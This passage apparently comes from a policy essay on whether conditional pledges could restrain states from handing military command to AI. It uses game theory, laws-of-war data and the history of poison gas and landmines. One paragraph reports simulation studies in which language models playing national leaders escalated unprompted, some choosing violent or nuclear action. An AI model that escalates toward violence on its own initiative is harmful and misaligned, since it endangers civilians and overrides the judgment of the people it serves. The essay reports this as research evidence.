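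A can make its pledge last longer by waiting for more evidence before it acts. If it acts only after alarms in two periods running, and the errors are independent, the average life of the pledge rises from 20 periods to 420. Waiting also gives B one more period of advantage, which matters little unless the lag is already close to the limit. But the errors may well not be independent, because an agency that misreads a rival's software one year is likely to misread it the same way the next, especially if it is relying on the same source.

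A shorter punishment would help too. With a lag of one period, two periods of matching followed by a return to restraint are enough to deter any government with a discount factor above about 0.62. A false alarm would then lead to two bad periods for both sides instead of making all the remaining ones bad. But this works only if A still has the planning staff to go back to human command. Oye also notes that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapons system even when a rival's conduct would justify it. A government may therefore end up matching permanently, whatever its pledge provides.

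### What people do when signals are unreliable

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied how people handle this problem in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). In a Harvard laboratory, 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, anonymously and by computer. After each round there was a 7/8 chance that the same pair would play another, so a game lasted about eight rounds on average. In the main treatments, each choice also had a 1/8 chance of being reversed by the computer. Players knew the error rate and were told when their own choice had been reversed, but they saw only the move their partner ended up making, not the one their partner had intended.

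The researchers varied how much a cooperative move gave the partner relative to its cost. At a ratio of 1.5, the players had no stable way to cooperate, and they cooperated in 32 percent of rounds. At ratios of 2, 2.5 and 4, where stable cooperation was possible, they cooperated in 49, 61 and 59 percent.

In those three treatments, players who had been cooperating with a partner ignored the partner's first defection about two thirds of the time, compared with 42 percent in a treatment with a ratio of 4 and no errors. Many said afterwards that they had attributed the first defection to the computer. An estimated 6 to 9 percent of players used strict tit-for-tat, while about 60 percent used strategies that waited for a second or third defection before responding. Fudenberg and colleagues found that successful strategies were slow to retaliate and that many of them also returned to cooperation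 after punishing. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in the research-methods group's "atlas" of replications, records one attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded.

Tit-for-tat did badly because a single error could set two players alternating between cooperation and defection, each copying the other's last move. A common, more patient strategy was to defect only after two defections in a row, but a partner can beat it by defecting every other round. A rival could similarly exploit a pledge to match it only after two consecutive alarms, by delegating during one exercise or crisis and restoring human command before the next review.

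Moderate noise did not appear to reduce cooperation. With a ratio of 4, players cooperated in 78 percent of rounds when there were no errors and 82 percent when the error rate was 1/16, a difference that was not statistically significant. At an error rate of 1/8, cooperation fell to 59 percent. So a conditional pledge might survive some false alarms if the governments expected them and made allowances for them.

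Reading more than this into the experiment would be unwise, because the players knew exactly how often errors happened and risked losing only a few cents by misplacing their trust. Government officials would have to guess at the error rate, and the public might expect them to respond to the first alleged breach.

### What states did in twentieth-century wars

The best evidence on states comes from the political scientist James Morrow. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) found that reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Draft chapters of his later book, *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009), give the figures in more detail and cover the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. For each pair of enemies, Morrow and a team of assistants graded how each had treated the other on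 nine subjects, including prisoners, civilians, aerial bombing and chemical and biological weapons. They rated compliance on four levels, based on how serious and how frequent the violations were.

Among the 947 cases with real evidence behind them, states complied fully in 41 percent and ignored the rules almost entirely in 6 percent. Enemies tended to behave alike, with conduct at the same level in 580 of 1,066 observations and more than one level apart in only 76. After adjusting for other influences, Morrow found that when the enemy's conduct changed from full compliance to none, a state's own compliance fell by roughly one level. States did respond to violations, but less than fully, and Morrow concludes that reciprocity in war is not a tit-for-tat process.

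After one side's first violation on a subject, the estimated chance that the other side would respond with its own was almost five in six within five days and 95 percent within a month. In the terms of the repeated game, k was very short. A country quickly notices when an enemy shells its soldiers with gas or sinks its merchant ships, but delegation would be much harder to notice.

States that broke the rules usually did so early. The daily risk of a first violation fell by more than half in the first month of fighting. Morrow also examined fewer than twenty cases in which a state began serious violations sooner than the statistical model predicted, and judged that in at least eleven the violation favoured that state even if the enemy retaliated. A threat to answer in kind deters only if the state making it can carry it out and doing so would hurt the other side. Italy could bomb Ethiopian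 civilians in the 1930s because Ethiopia had too few aircraft to reply.

Compliance also depended on who could break the rule. It was best for chemical and biological weapons, which soldiers cannot use unless their commanders issue them, and worst for the treatment of civilians, whom any soldier with a rifle can harm. Violations by individuals make it hard to tell whether a government is trying to comply, and they can lead to a cycle of revenge that neither government ordered.

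Delegation can be a central decision, as when a government buys campaign-planning software and gives it authority. It can also spread without any such decision, as officers come to approve the software's plans routinely. If most delegation happened in the second way, Morrow's results suggest that reciprocity would restrain it poorly.

The grades behind these findings each cover a whole war, so they can't be used to trace individual violations and the responses to them. For obscure wars, the evidence was sometimes a single sentence in a history book. A violation that quickly followed the enemy's may have been retaliation, or the second state may have planned it all along. When both sides behaved well, Morrow could not tell whether they feared retaliation or would have restrained themselves anyway. The published book, *Order within anarchy*, keeps the main conclusions about joint ratification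 and early violations.

Morrow's 2007 article reports that ratifying a treaty was associated with better conduct among democracies but not among other governments. The draft adds that compliance was worst overall when only one side had ratified. A survey experiment in Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* gives qualified support to the idea that democracies may comply when they expect reciprocity. If that is right, a democracy might find a conditional pledge easier to defend at home, though an autocratic rival's signature would be little evidence that the rival would comply.

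Governments have not always wanted to depend on the threat to match a rival. Peeler's *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* recounts that when governments revised the Geneva Conventions after the Second World War, they removed the open forms of reciprocity, including reprisals and the rule that a convention applied only if every state in the war had joined it. Even so, *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die*, an essay from West Point's Lieber Institute, argues that humanitarian practice still depends on a looser reciprocity, in which soldiers treat prisoners decently partly because they want the enemy and the world to see them as deserving the same treatment.

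### Punishing a rival and keeping pace with it

The repeated game assumes that when A matches B, B ends up much worse off than if it had never cheated, getting 1 from mutual delegation instead of 3 from mutual restraint. This assumption may be wrong for delegation.

An in-kind response answers a breach with the same forbidden act. It may *punish* the rival, leaving it worse off than before the breach, or it may only let the responding state *keep pace*, removing the rival's advantage without harming it further. An army that answers gas with gas does both, since it injures enemy soldiers who would otherwise have been safe. A state that answers delegation with delegation does not directly injure anyone. It speeds up its own decisions, so the rival loses its lead and again faces an opponent of about equal speed.

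Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, drew a related distinction between forces for reprisal, which can hurt an enemy's society but cannot attack its strategic forces, and forces built for military engagement. Schelling compared two opposed reprisal forces to an exchange of hostages, and argued that they could be more stabilising because they gave neither side a temptation to strike first. An AI system that directs campaigns clearly belongs with the forces built for military engagement. It helps a side win, so each side is tempted to acquire it, and threatening to do so is not much like holding a hostage.

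If mutual delegation gives each state a payoff of P, the condition for restraint becomes d^k ≥ 2/(5 − P). The table shows the discount factor B needs to be deterred as P approaches 3, the payoff from mutual restraint.

| Value of mutual delegation (P) | Answer after 1 period | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
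| 3 | No deterrence | No deterrence | No deterrence |

In the last row, matching only restores equality. B gets 5 while its lead lasts and 3 from then on, so it is better off for having cheated, however quickly A responds and however patient B is. A parity clause may still be worth having because it stops A from falling behind permanently, but it does nothing to prevent the breach.

The threat's effect therefore depends largely on which state is better at using AI. If A has the better software, B will be behind once both have delegated, so A's threat is a real punishment. If B has the better software, it may still be ahead after A matches it, so it has little to fear. A parity clause is likely to deter a rival that is worse at using AI, which had less to gain from delegating anyway, and to have the least effect on a rival that is better at it.

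Keeping pace quickly also requires software, training and plans prepared before the breach, which a rival could easily take for the breach itself.

### Whether shared danger is enough of a deterrent

The best reply is that matching does punish, because both states would be in danger if both delegated command to machines. According to CNAS, when machines on both sides act faster than people can follow, a minor misstep or an accident could grow into a catastrophe before anyone could intervene, and the war could become much harder to end. B would then have something to lose from A's delegation even if B kept pace on the battlefield.

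Some experiments support this fear. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played the leaders of countries in a simulated world. All five escalated early, sometimes in sudden and hard-to-predict ways, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues reported similar dangers in a 2025 study of twelve newer models, and better reasoning did not remove them. Companies have since replaced all of these models with far more capable ones, so the results are weak evidence about the systems that armies could now field. They do show that models can escalate without anyone asking them to.

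In the repeated game, shared danger lowers P and makes cheating less attractive. But if P falls below 0, A's payoff from holding back alone, the game becomes chicken and A no longer wants to carry out its threat. With P just above 0 and a ten-period lag, a discount factor of about 0.91 is enough to deter B, compared with 0.93 when P is 1. So a danger mild enough to keep A's threat fully believable adds very little to the deterrent.

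But a frightening threat does not have to be fully believable to work. Suppose that in the game of chicken B moves first and thinks there is a probability q that A will match it, perhaps out of panic or because A's generals insist. B expects 5(1 − q) from delegating and 3 from restraint, so it will hold back if q is above 40 percent. If both states delegating would be a disaster worth −100 to each, B will hold back once q is above about 2 percent. A conditional pledge could plausibly raise q by that much, since it would give A's generals a public text to cite when they argue for matching B.

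This argument seems serious and may be the strongest one for a parity clause. It depends on two conditions. The first is that the danger comes mainly from the *second* delegated command. If a single one were enough to start a war by mistake, B would already be running most of the risk, and A's threat would add little. Two fast systems reacting to each other seem more dangerous than one facing a human staff, but nobody has measured by how much.

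For the threat to work, B must also believe that mutual delegation is dangerous. A government that delegates because it trusts its software is likely to think that the software will handle an automated opponent too, and it would rate mutual delegation much higher than A does. That government is also the one most in need of deterring. Against it, A would do better to threaten something that B cannot doubt would hurt it, and that A can do while keeping its own commanders in charge. This would be a substitute response, which answers a breach by other means, such as the sanctions that Bush proposed for chemical weapons in 1991. Morrow found little sign that states at war regularly answered a violation of one rule by breaking a different one. That finding does not cover sanctions, extra weapons or help to the victim, none of which breaks the laws of war.

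## Chemical weapons: restraint with and without the right to retaliate

Poison gas is the strongest historical case for a conditional pledge. In the Second World War, the main powers held stocks of gas and claimed the right to answer gas with gas, and none of them waged gas warfare on an enemy that could reply in kind. Governments later dropped the condition. In 1991 the United States announced that it would give up retaliating with chemical weapons, and since 1997 a treaty has bound its parties never to use them, whatever an enemy does.

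### A ban that allowed a reply

In the 1925 Geneva Protocol, the parties agreed only "to be bound as between themselves". According to The Trench, this phrase made the Protocol a contract, so a breach by one party freed its opponent to reply with gas, even if the opponent had made no reservation. The reservations stated this right explicitly. NTI calls the one France adopted in May 1926 instructive. *Geneva Protocol 1925*, a list of the parties, shows that the Soviet Union made the same two reservations in 1928 as Britain did in 1930. The United States ratified only in 1975, and it reserved the right to retaliate with chemical weapons but not biological ones.

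The Protocol in effect banned only the first use of gas. It left governments free to develop, make and store unlimited amounts, which they would need in order to retaliate, and it had no means of verification. In 1920, the League of Nations' military advisers had held that limits on peacetime production would not restrict use in war. René Viviani, a French delegate, thought the manufacture of gas would be even harder to prevent than that of guns.

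### Roosevelt's threat

The United States was not a party to the Protocol during the war, so its policy rested on presidential statements. Dunn (1943), in *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation*, records that on 29 April 1943 Franklin Roosevelt saw "no useful purpose" in acting, given a recent warning by Winston Churchill. On 8 June, Roosevelt issued his own warning, citing reports that the Axis powers were seriously considering using gas.

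In the statement, quoted at length by the historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon in *Pressing at the Limits*, Roosevelt promised that the United States would never use chemical weapons first. He also said it would treat a gas attack on any of the United Nations (the wartime Allies) as an attack on itself, and promised "full and swift retaliation in kind". A press report of the time, Papers Past's *Gas Warfare*, lists the targets as munition centres, seaports and other military objectives throughout the attacker's territory. Churchill had gone further in May 1942, threatening to spread gas over German towns and cities if Germany used it on the Soviet Union.

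Roosevelt's pledge specified the forbidden act, the states covered, the trigger and the response, which is more than most conditional pledges do, but it did not specify the evidence required. The same omission had alarmed the British chiefs of staff when Churchill made his pledge to Stalin. According to the political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, they had no way to check a Soviet claim that Germany had used gas, so a mistaken or invented one could have drawn Britain into a gas war.

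Berlin radio answered that the "Anglo-Saxons" always wanted an alibi for using banned weapons, as Evening Post's *German Repudiation* (1943) reported. This was propaganda, but a government that announces when it will use a weapon, and then ships the weapon overseas, does look much like one that is planning to use it.

The promise also had limits not stated in its wording. In September 1944 the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation, a small and controversial group in Washington, asked the American Joint Chiefs of Staff to threaten Germany with gas unless it stopped gassing Jews. Advisers to the chiefs argued that Germany would continue anyway, and that the United States would then have to start a gas war or back down. The chiefs replied that the proposal was not a matter for them. Van Courtland Moon concludes that the pledges protected the members of a military coalition, and that the Jews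 of occupied Europe had no government or army in it.

### Japan and China

China was a member of the coalition, but the threat did not protect it either. Japan had used chemical weapons there since 1937, according to *This Day In History*. Welles's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that in 1942 the Chinese government reported gas shells and gas bombs in eastern Chekiang (now Zhejiang) and asked Washington to threaten retaliation. On 5 June, Roosevelt (1942) did so in *Statement on Japanese Use of Poison Gas*, declaring that if Japan "persists in this inhuman form of warfare", the United States would retaliate "in kind and in full measure".

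Japan kept using gas, and the United States did not retaliate. Britain responded in much the same way. Legro found that the reports reaching London in 1942 left little doubt that Japan was using gas, but the army preferred to ignore them because British retaliation might have led to gas warfare in India. Even in 1944, when India was no longer at risk, the chiefs of staff refused to accept the evidence.

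Japan used gas on an enemy that could not retaliate in kind, but did not wage gas warfare on American forces, which could. This is probably the best evidence that the threat of retaliation mattered. Italy had likewise used mustard gas on Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. But Japan's case also suggests that a retaliation clause may do little to protect a weaker state that relies on another government to retaliate. The clause permits retaliation without requiring it, and a government that does not want to retaliate can always ask for better evidence that gas was used.

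### Why the major powers held back

Historians largely agree on the reasons for the restraint between the major powers, but dispute how much each one explains. In *Norms and Deterrence*, the political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald list these reasons as mutual warnings of retaliation; revulsion at gas, backed by public opinion and the Protocol; and armed forces that were not ready to use gas.

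Price and Tannenwald do not think deterrence can explain the whole pattern, because states have also refrained when nobody could retaliate. Their examples include the Spanish Civil War, Korea, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, and Vietnam. The American campaign against Japanese troops dug into caves and tunnels on Pacific islands bears most directly on Roosevelt's pledge. Gas would have been very effective there, and Price and Tannenwald see no threat of retaliation that could have prevented its use. Vietnam is a less clear example, because American forces used tear gas and herbicides there. But the Pacific case is evidence against the view that fear alone kept gas off the battlefield. Roosevelt had promised not to use gas first, and the United States kept that promise even though Japan's gas attacks on China had arguably released it.

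Lack of readiness was one reason gas was not used. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, notes that Germany began the war with many of its newest agents not yet in a form it could deliver. Early victories with ordinary weapons and growing shortages of raw materials then made gas a lower priority. American preparations were still behind schedule in the summer of 1944. But this lack of readiness itself needs explaining, because armies that expected gas warfare had had twenty years to prepare for it. Price and Tannenwald argue that legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon.

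Legro's earlier article gives a different answer, based on what officers thought war should look like. British army officers disliked gas because it complicated the battlefield and brought civilian chemists into military business. The Royal Air Force (RAF) did not want to give up bomber space that could carry explosives and incendiaries. German doctrine relied on fast movement, but gas slowed an advance and clogged supply lines. Legro argues that neither country's armed forces wanted a gas war, so both looked for reasons to overlook incidents that could have started one.

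There were several such incidents. In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas and killed some German soldiers. The German army assumed, correctly but without much evidence, that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the episode as propaganda. In the summer of 1941 German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve of their soldiers had mustard wounds. They conceded that the Soviets had perhaps dropped a single gas bomb, but took no action. At Anzio in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied depot and released a cloud of gas that drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander sent word that it was an accident, and the German commander believed him.

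Bombing, by contrast, escalated. On 24 August 1940 twelve German aircraft missed their targets and hit London, killing four people. Churchill responded by sending about a hundred bombers to Berlin. Legro thinks Britain had good reason to suspect an accident, but the RAF had spent two decades preparing to bomb cities and had been lobbying for permission. He examines seven cases of submarine, air and gas warfare and finds that military culture correctly predicts whether an incident led to escalation in all seven, and that none of three rival theories predicts all seven.

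Seven cases is a small sample, and fear of retaliation would also give an army a reason to play down an incident. In Legro's later account, the German army had "no qualms" about gas and was significantly influenced by fear of an Allied reply, which fits poorly with the emphasis on culture. The comparison with bombing is still hard to dismiss, because both sides bombed cities even though the other could retaliate.

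Price and Tannenwald ask why leaders feared retaliation with gas more than firebombing or submarine attacks on civilian ships, which were also terrible. They answer that decades of condemnation had marked gas as a weapon whose use would cross a line. On this account, the taboo was part of what made the threat of retaliation frightening, so the two were not really alternatives. The taboo was clearly not enough by itself, since Italy used gas against Ethiopia and Japan used it against China.

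Roosevelt's kind of pledge probably worked between the major powers because their armed forces wanted to avoid using gas. A false alarm is much less dangerous when the army that receives it is reluctant to retaliate.

### The cost of readiness at Bari

To make the threat credible, the Allies had to keep gas close to the front. In November 1943 the American cargo ship *John Harvey* reached Bari, a crowded port in southern Italy, with 2,000 mustard bombs for use if Germany started a gas war. Few people knew what was on board, so the ship got no priority for unloading. It was still waiting on the evening of 2 December when German bombers attacked. Debris from another vessel set the ship on fire, and it exploded, killing everyone aboard. Mustard mixed with the oil on the water and with the smoke over the harbour.

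The doctors did not know about the gas, so they wrapped oil-soaked survivors in blankets and left them for 12 to 24 hours while treating cases that looked more urgent. Men who had cleaned off the oil themselves came to no serious harm, according to the Navy Department Library's *Naval Armed Guard at Bari, Italy* (1946).

Two official American accounts count 628 mustard casualties among servicemen and merchant seamen, including 69 deaths. The Navy's page attributes these deaths wholly or partly to the gas, and the Military Health System's *Mustard Disaster at Bari* (2015) places them in the first two weeks, so the final toll was probably higher. Weapons and Warfare gives 83 deaths, and the Naval Historical Society of Australia gives about 100 among 617 known casualties. Nobody counted the civilians whom the gas injured or killed. Legro writes that some 1,000 civilians died at Bari, but the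 Military Health System gives about 1,000 as a conservative estimate of civilian *casualties* from the whole raid, which would include the wounded.

Churchill insisted on hiding the role of the gas to avoid giving Germany a propaganda victory. The Military Health System thinks this may have cost lives, because more victims might have sought proper treatment if they had known. The raid could also have started the chemical war that the cargo was meant to prevent. Some people at first believed that the Germans had dropped the mustard gas, until a bomb casing with American markings was recovered from the harbour. When it became clear that the secret would get out, the Allied command drafted a statement that called the accident "a calculated risk" and repeated that the Allies would not use gas first.

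The policy may still have been right. If the threat of retaliation prevented gas warfare in Europe, it saved far more people than died at Bari. But those deaths should count as a harm of the policy, because a state that had given up retaliation in kind would have had no reason to send the ship.

### Eighteen years without production

The United States stopped making chemical weapons in 1969 and did not resume until December 1987. During the halt, it kept its existing stock and its policy of using gas only if an enemy did so first. The halt therefore limited production without giving up retaliation, and no Soviet action could end it automatically. Without new production, the arsenal deteriorated. According to *America's Options If Iraq Uses Chemical Weapons* (Johns, 1990), most of the old munitions were unreliable by 1990, and the United States had begun producing "binary" shells, which mix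 two less dangerous chemicals into a nerve agent after firing.

The Reagan administration justified the new shells by arguing that Moscow had used the American pause to build a superior arsenal. Opponents in Congress doubted the estimates of Soviet stocks and thought the existing American weapons were enough to deter an attack. It later became clearer that the Soviet Union had kept producing chemical weapons and had developed a new family of nerve agents, the Novichoks, during those years. Mikhail Gorbachev said in April 1987 that production had stopped. When the two countries declared their stocks under the later treaty, Russia reported about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000.

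The Soviet Union plainly did not copy American restraint, but it is less clear that Moscow exploited it. To do so, Moscow would have had to gain an advantage from the American halt that it could not otherwise have had. Soviet planners may well have built the same arsenal anyway. Their secret biological weapons programme suggests this, since it continued after a treaty had banned it. A lead in tonnage was also of doubtful use while the United States could still retaliate with thousands of tonnes of its own. The stronger complaint was that American weapons were deteriorating, and the United States could have fixed that by replacing old shells without trying to match the Soviet total.

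Supporters of the binary programme also credited it with getting the Soviet Union to negotiate, but the timing is ambiguous. The Soviet Union accepted mandatory short-notice inspections in August 1987, after Congress had approved money for American production but before production resumed. In June 1990 Bush and Gorbachev agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each.

### Giving up the right to retaliate

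Even then the United States planned to keep a reserve. Bush told the United Nations in September 1989 that the United States would destroy 98 percent of its stock within eight years of a treaty taking effect, provided the Soviet Union joined, and the rest only after every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined. The second condition was meant to pressure countries that stayed out, but any one of them could keep the American reserve in existence by refusing to join, and the reserve gave them an argument for keeping their own.

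In May 1991 Bush dropped both the reserve and the right to retaliate, effective when the treaty entered into force. To put pressure on countries outside the treaty, he instead proposed that parties refuse to trade with them in materials for chemical weapons. He also offered other governments technical help destroying their stocks, and called for a target date and continuous negotiations.

Spring (1991) argued against the change in *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group in Washington. Spring wanted Bush to keep a small stock for retaliation, because otherwise only "outlaw nations" would have the weapons, and countries that obeyed the ban would face attack by those that refused to sign it. Johns had given a more practical reason the year before, during the crisis that followed Iraq's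 invasion of Kuwait. Protective suits are hot, clumsy and hard to see out of, and an army that faces no chemical threat need not wear them. The possibility of an American chemical reply would force Iraqi soldiers into the same gear. This argument is less about punishment than about keeping both armies equally encumbered, which sanctions would not do.

In the Gulf War of early 1991, Iraq had mustard and nerve agents but, by official Western accounts, did not use them, as Zanders (1995) notes in *The 2nd Gulf War and the CBW Threat*. The United States still had chemical weapons, so Spring's side could credit deterrence in kind. But James Baker, then secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that Bush had privately decided against a chemical or nuclear reply and had chosen to threaten the Iraqi regime's survival. Iraq could not have known that Bush had ruled out such a reply, so the episode does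 not show which threat it feared.

Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention on 7 August 1992 (Fitzwater, 1992, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Chemical Weapons Convention*), less than fifteen months after Bush's announcement. Zanders thinks the war itself drove the talks to their end, so crediting the announcement alone would go too far. But the final text adopted the form Bush had proposed, with no reserve stocks and no right of retaliation.

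Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons. The Trench contrasts this with the Geneva Protocol, because each state now commits itself individually and stays bound whatever another state does. The convention allows no reservations to its articles, and most states have withdrawn their old reservations to the Protocol. A party can still leave on 90 days' notice, under a supreme-interests clause like the one in China's proposed no-first-use treaty, so a government that wants to retaliate with gas must first announce that it is leaving.

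The convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, and Bush's renunciation took effect with it. He had promised to destroy the whole stock within ten years, which meant by April 2007. The United States destroyed its last chemical munition on 7 July 2023, more than sixteen years late. It also missed April 2012, the latest extended deadline the convention allowed. Much of the delay came from safety concerns and local opposition to incineration, which led Congress to fund other methods at sites in Colorado and Kentucky.

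International inspectors monitored the stock and the weapons were decaying, so a suspicious rival had less reason to see the delay as hedging than the dates suggest. The delay mainly shows that an unconditional promise to *do* something can fail for reasons unrelated to rivals. Washington needed no factories or budget to keep its promise not to use the weapons, and no country's conduct has led it to withdraw that promise.

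### What replaced retaliation in kind

The convention replaced the threat of gas with inspections, help for victims, and penalties that governments must agree on case by case. The conventional and nuclear forces of the major powers, which Bush's statement did not restrict, still backed these measures. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) argues that these powers accepted the ban when nuclear weapons had made chemical ones redundant for them. If so, they gave up less than it seemed by renouncing retaliation in kind.

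Syria tested the arrangement. By June 2013 the White House had concluded that Bashar al-Assad's government had used sarin, a nerve agent, several times on a small scale. There was little response, and Good Authority suggests that Assad may have taken this as permission for the much larger attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, on 21 August. The United States, France and Britain then discussed military strikes. Russia proposed that Syria join the convention and give up its weapons, and Syria agreed. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* recounts that the strikes never took place and that the Security Council could not agree on a process for assigning blame.

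A substitute threat therefore removed most of Syria's declared arsenal without anyone else using gas, which retaliation in kind could hardly have done. But Syrian forces went on to use chlorine, and used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The United States responded with cruise missiles, and a year later struck again with Britain and France after an attack on Douma. The responses varied so much that Assad could not have predicted them, which is a serious weakness in a deterrent. A right to reply with gas would not have helped, though, because the victims were rebels and civilians with no gas of their own, and no outside power would have gassed Damascus for them.

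Scholars disagree about how Syria's use of chemical weapons affected the ban. Price (2019), in *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, examined the violations, other states' reactions and the state of the institutions, and concluded that the ban was not eroding overall. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, had pointed out that the Ghouta attack moved foreign governments to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that inconsistent enforcement threatens a once-robust norm. A book also titled *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo* argues that governments used the taboo for their own ends and that applying it made the Syrian crisis worse. Price's measure seems better for judging whether the pledge survived. Other states did not respond to Syria's breach by resuming chemical weapons programmes, whereas under the Geneva Protocol a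 breach could release the victim from its pledge and start a chain of further use.

The war in Ukraine is a harder test, because Russia is a major power and a party to the convention. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using riot-control agents and chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, reported in November 2024 and again in 2025 that samples from the front contained CS, a tear gas that the convention forbids as a method of warfare. The OPCW did not say in those reports who had used it. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russia's use of chemical weapons had become widespread. Russia denies the charge and accuses Ukraine of similar acts.

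Western governments responded with sanctions on the Russian units and institutes they held responsible. These probably added little to the pressure on Moscow, which was already under heavy sanctions for the invasion. A substitute for retaliation in kind loses much of its force once a government has used it for something else. Even so, the reported agents are mostly ones meant to drive soldiers out of trenches, and Russia has not openly claimed a right to use them. Their use has weakened the ban at its margins and could weaken it further if the consequences remain small.

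### What AI in command would have to share with gas

Gas leaves evidence that the attacker does not control, such as burns that doctors can see and soil that laboratories can test. This evidence was enough to show that someone had used a chemical agent, even where governments could not agree on who had done it. Delegating command to a machine leaves no comparable trace on the victims, because a shell does the same damage whether a person or a machine chose the target. A treaty modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would therefore give inspectors little to find.

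The armed forces would also have to dislike what they had given up. Officers in Britain and Germany thought gas got in the way of the war they wanted to fight. Planning software could give them faster staff work and quicker attacks, so on Legro's argument it seems closer to strategic bombing than to gas. If so, a government with a conditional pledge might treat an ambiguous report about a rival's software as Churchill treated the bombs on London. Some commanders may resent a machine that takes over their work, as their predecessors resented the chemists, but that seems a weak basis for lasting restraint.

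Price gives more reason for hope, because he does not think the taboo depends on the nature of the weapon. In *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Duck of Minerva, 2013), he doubts that chemical weapons are necessarily more horrible than others but still thinks the ban is worth upholding. The League's military advisers said in 1920 that gas was no crueller than certain other methods, provided armies used it only on combatants. People made the stigma, and they could presumably make one against machine command. But campaigners against gas could point to the casualties of the First World War, and a ban without a right to retaliate still came more than seventy years after the Protocol's predecessors in Versailles and Washington.

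Finally, a state that keeps its commanders in charge would need another way to make up for a rival's speed. The United States could give up gas in 1991 because it had other ways to win a war and punish an enemy. A state with larger forces, or with defences that do not depend on quick decisions, might be in a similar position if its rival delegated command. A weaker state might not, and sanctions imposed by its friends would not give its staff officers more time. Johns's point about protective suits applies fairly strongly to a weaker state, because it would be fighting under a handicap that its enemy had escaped.

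## Landmines: American pledges with exceptions, and a treaty without them

The United States could give up gas in 1991 because it had other ways to win a war. Its armed forces have been much less willing to give up anti-personnel landmines, small charges that explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Since 1992 American governments have restricted these mines, loosened the restrictions, restored them and loosened them again. Most of the restrictions came with an exception or a condition, but none of the conditions depended on whether a rival used mines. Most other countries have joined a 1997 treaty that forbids the mines whatever an enemy does.

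### A promise that depended on finding a substitute

In 1992 Congress halted exports of anti-personnel mines for one year, then kept extending the moratorium. It lasted until 2024, according to *Understanding Landmines*, a guide from the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobby group. The promise was easy to keep because it took no mines away from American forces.

President Bill Clinton went further in May 1996, announcing that American forces would stop using persistent mines everywhere except the Korean Peninsula. Persistent mines stay live until somebody sets them off or clears them. American forces could still use mines that destroy themselves after a set time anywhere until an international ban took effect. The argument for the Korean exception was that minefields would slow a North Korean army on the short road to Seoul. Because the exception was defined by place,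 nothing North Korea did could widen or end it.

American diplomats asked for a Korea exception in the treaty too, and the other governments refused. Clinton had been an early champion of a ban (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*), but the United States stayed out, saying it still needed the mines in Korea.

In 1998 Clinton promised that the United States would join the treaty by 2006 if it had found and fielded suitable substitutes. Whether this condition was met depended on the United States, not on any rival. The Pentagon, which wanted to keep the mines, ran the search for substitutes and had a large say in what counted as suitable. President George W. Bush dropped the goal of joining in 2004, as Just Security notes. He promised instead that after 2010 American forces would use no persistent mines, against people or vehicles, even in Korea. They could still use self-destructing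 mines anywhere, with no end date.

A government could make a similar promise about military command, for instance that people would take back campaign decisions once human staffs could plan fast enough. It might never judge that they could, and it could keep waiting indefinitely without breaking the promise.

### The same arguments, reversed every few years

Barack Obama's administration took five years to review the policy. In June 2014, according to Just Security, it banned the production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines, ordered another study of alternatives, and said it was "diligently" pursuing solutions that would "ultimately" let the United States join the treaty. In September it gave up using the mines outside Korea. The administration set no deadline for joining, whereas Clinton's promise had included a date, so Bush had to decide openly whether to keep it.

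Donald Trump cancelled Obama's landmine restrictions in January 2020. The White House said they could put American forces at "a severe disadvantage" in a war. In a set of questions and answers, the Department of Defense added that the strategic environment had changed since 2016 and that the United States now faced an era of strategic competition. It cited no new use of mines by China or Russia. Trump also transferred control of landmine policy from the President to the defence secretary, on the grounds that mines were a conventional weapon like any other.

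Early in Joe Biden's presidency, Janes reported, a Pentagon spokesman called landmines "a vital tool" that the military "cannot responsibly forgo". Later that day the press secretary, John Kirby, said that this was accurate but that the policy was under review. In June 2022 Biden reversed the policy again, largely restoring Obama's terms. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), the United States would not develop, produce or acquire anti-personnel mines, would not export them except for work such as mine clearance, and would not use them outside Korea. Nor would it help or encourage others to do what the treaty forbids, except in the Korean context.

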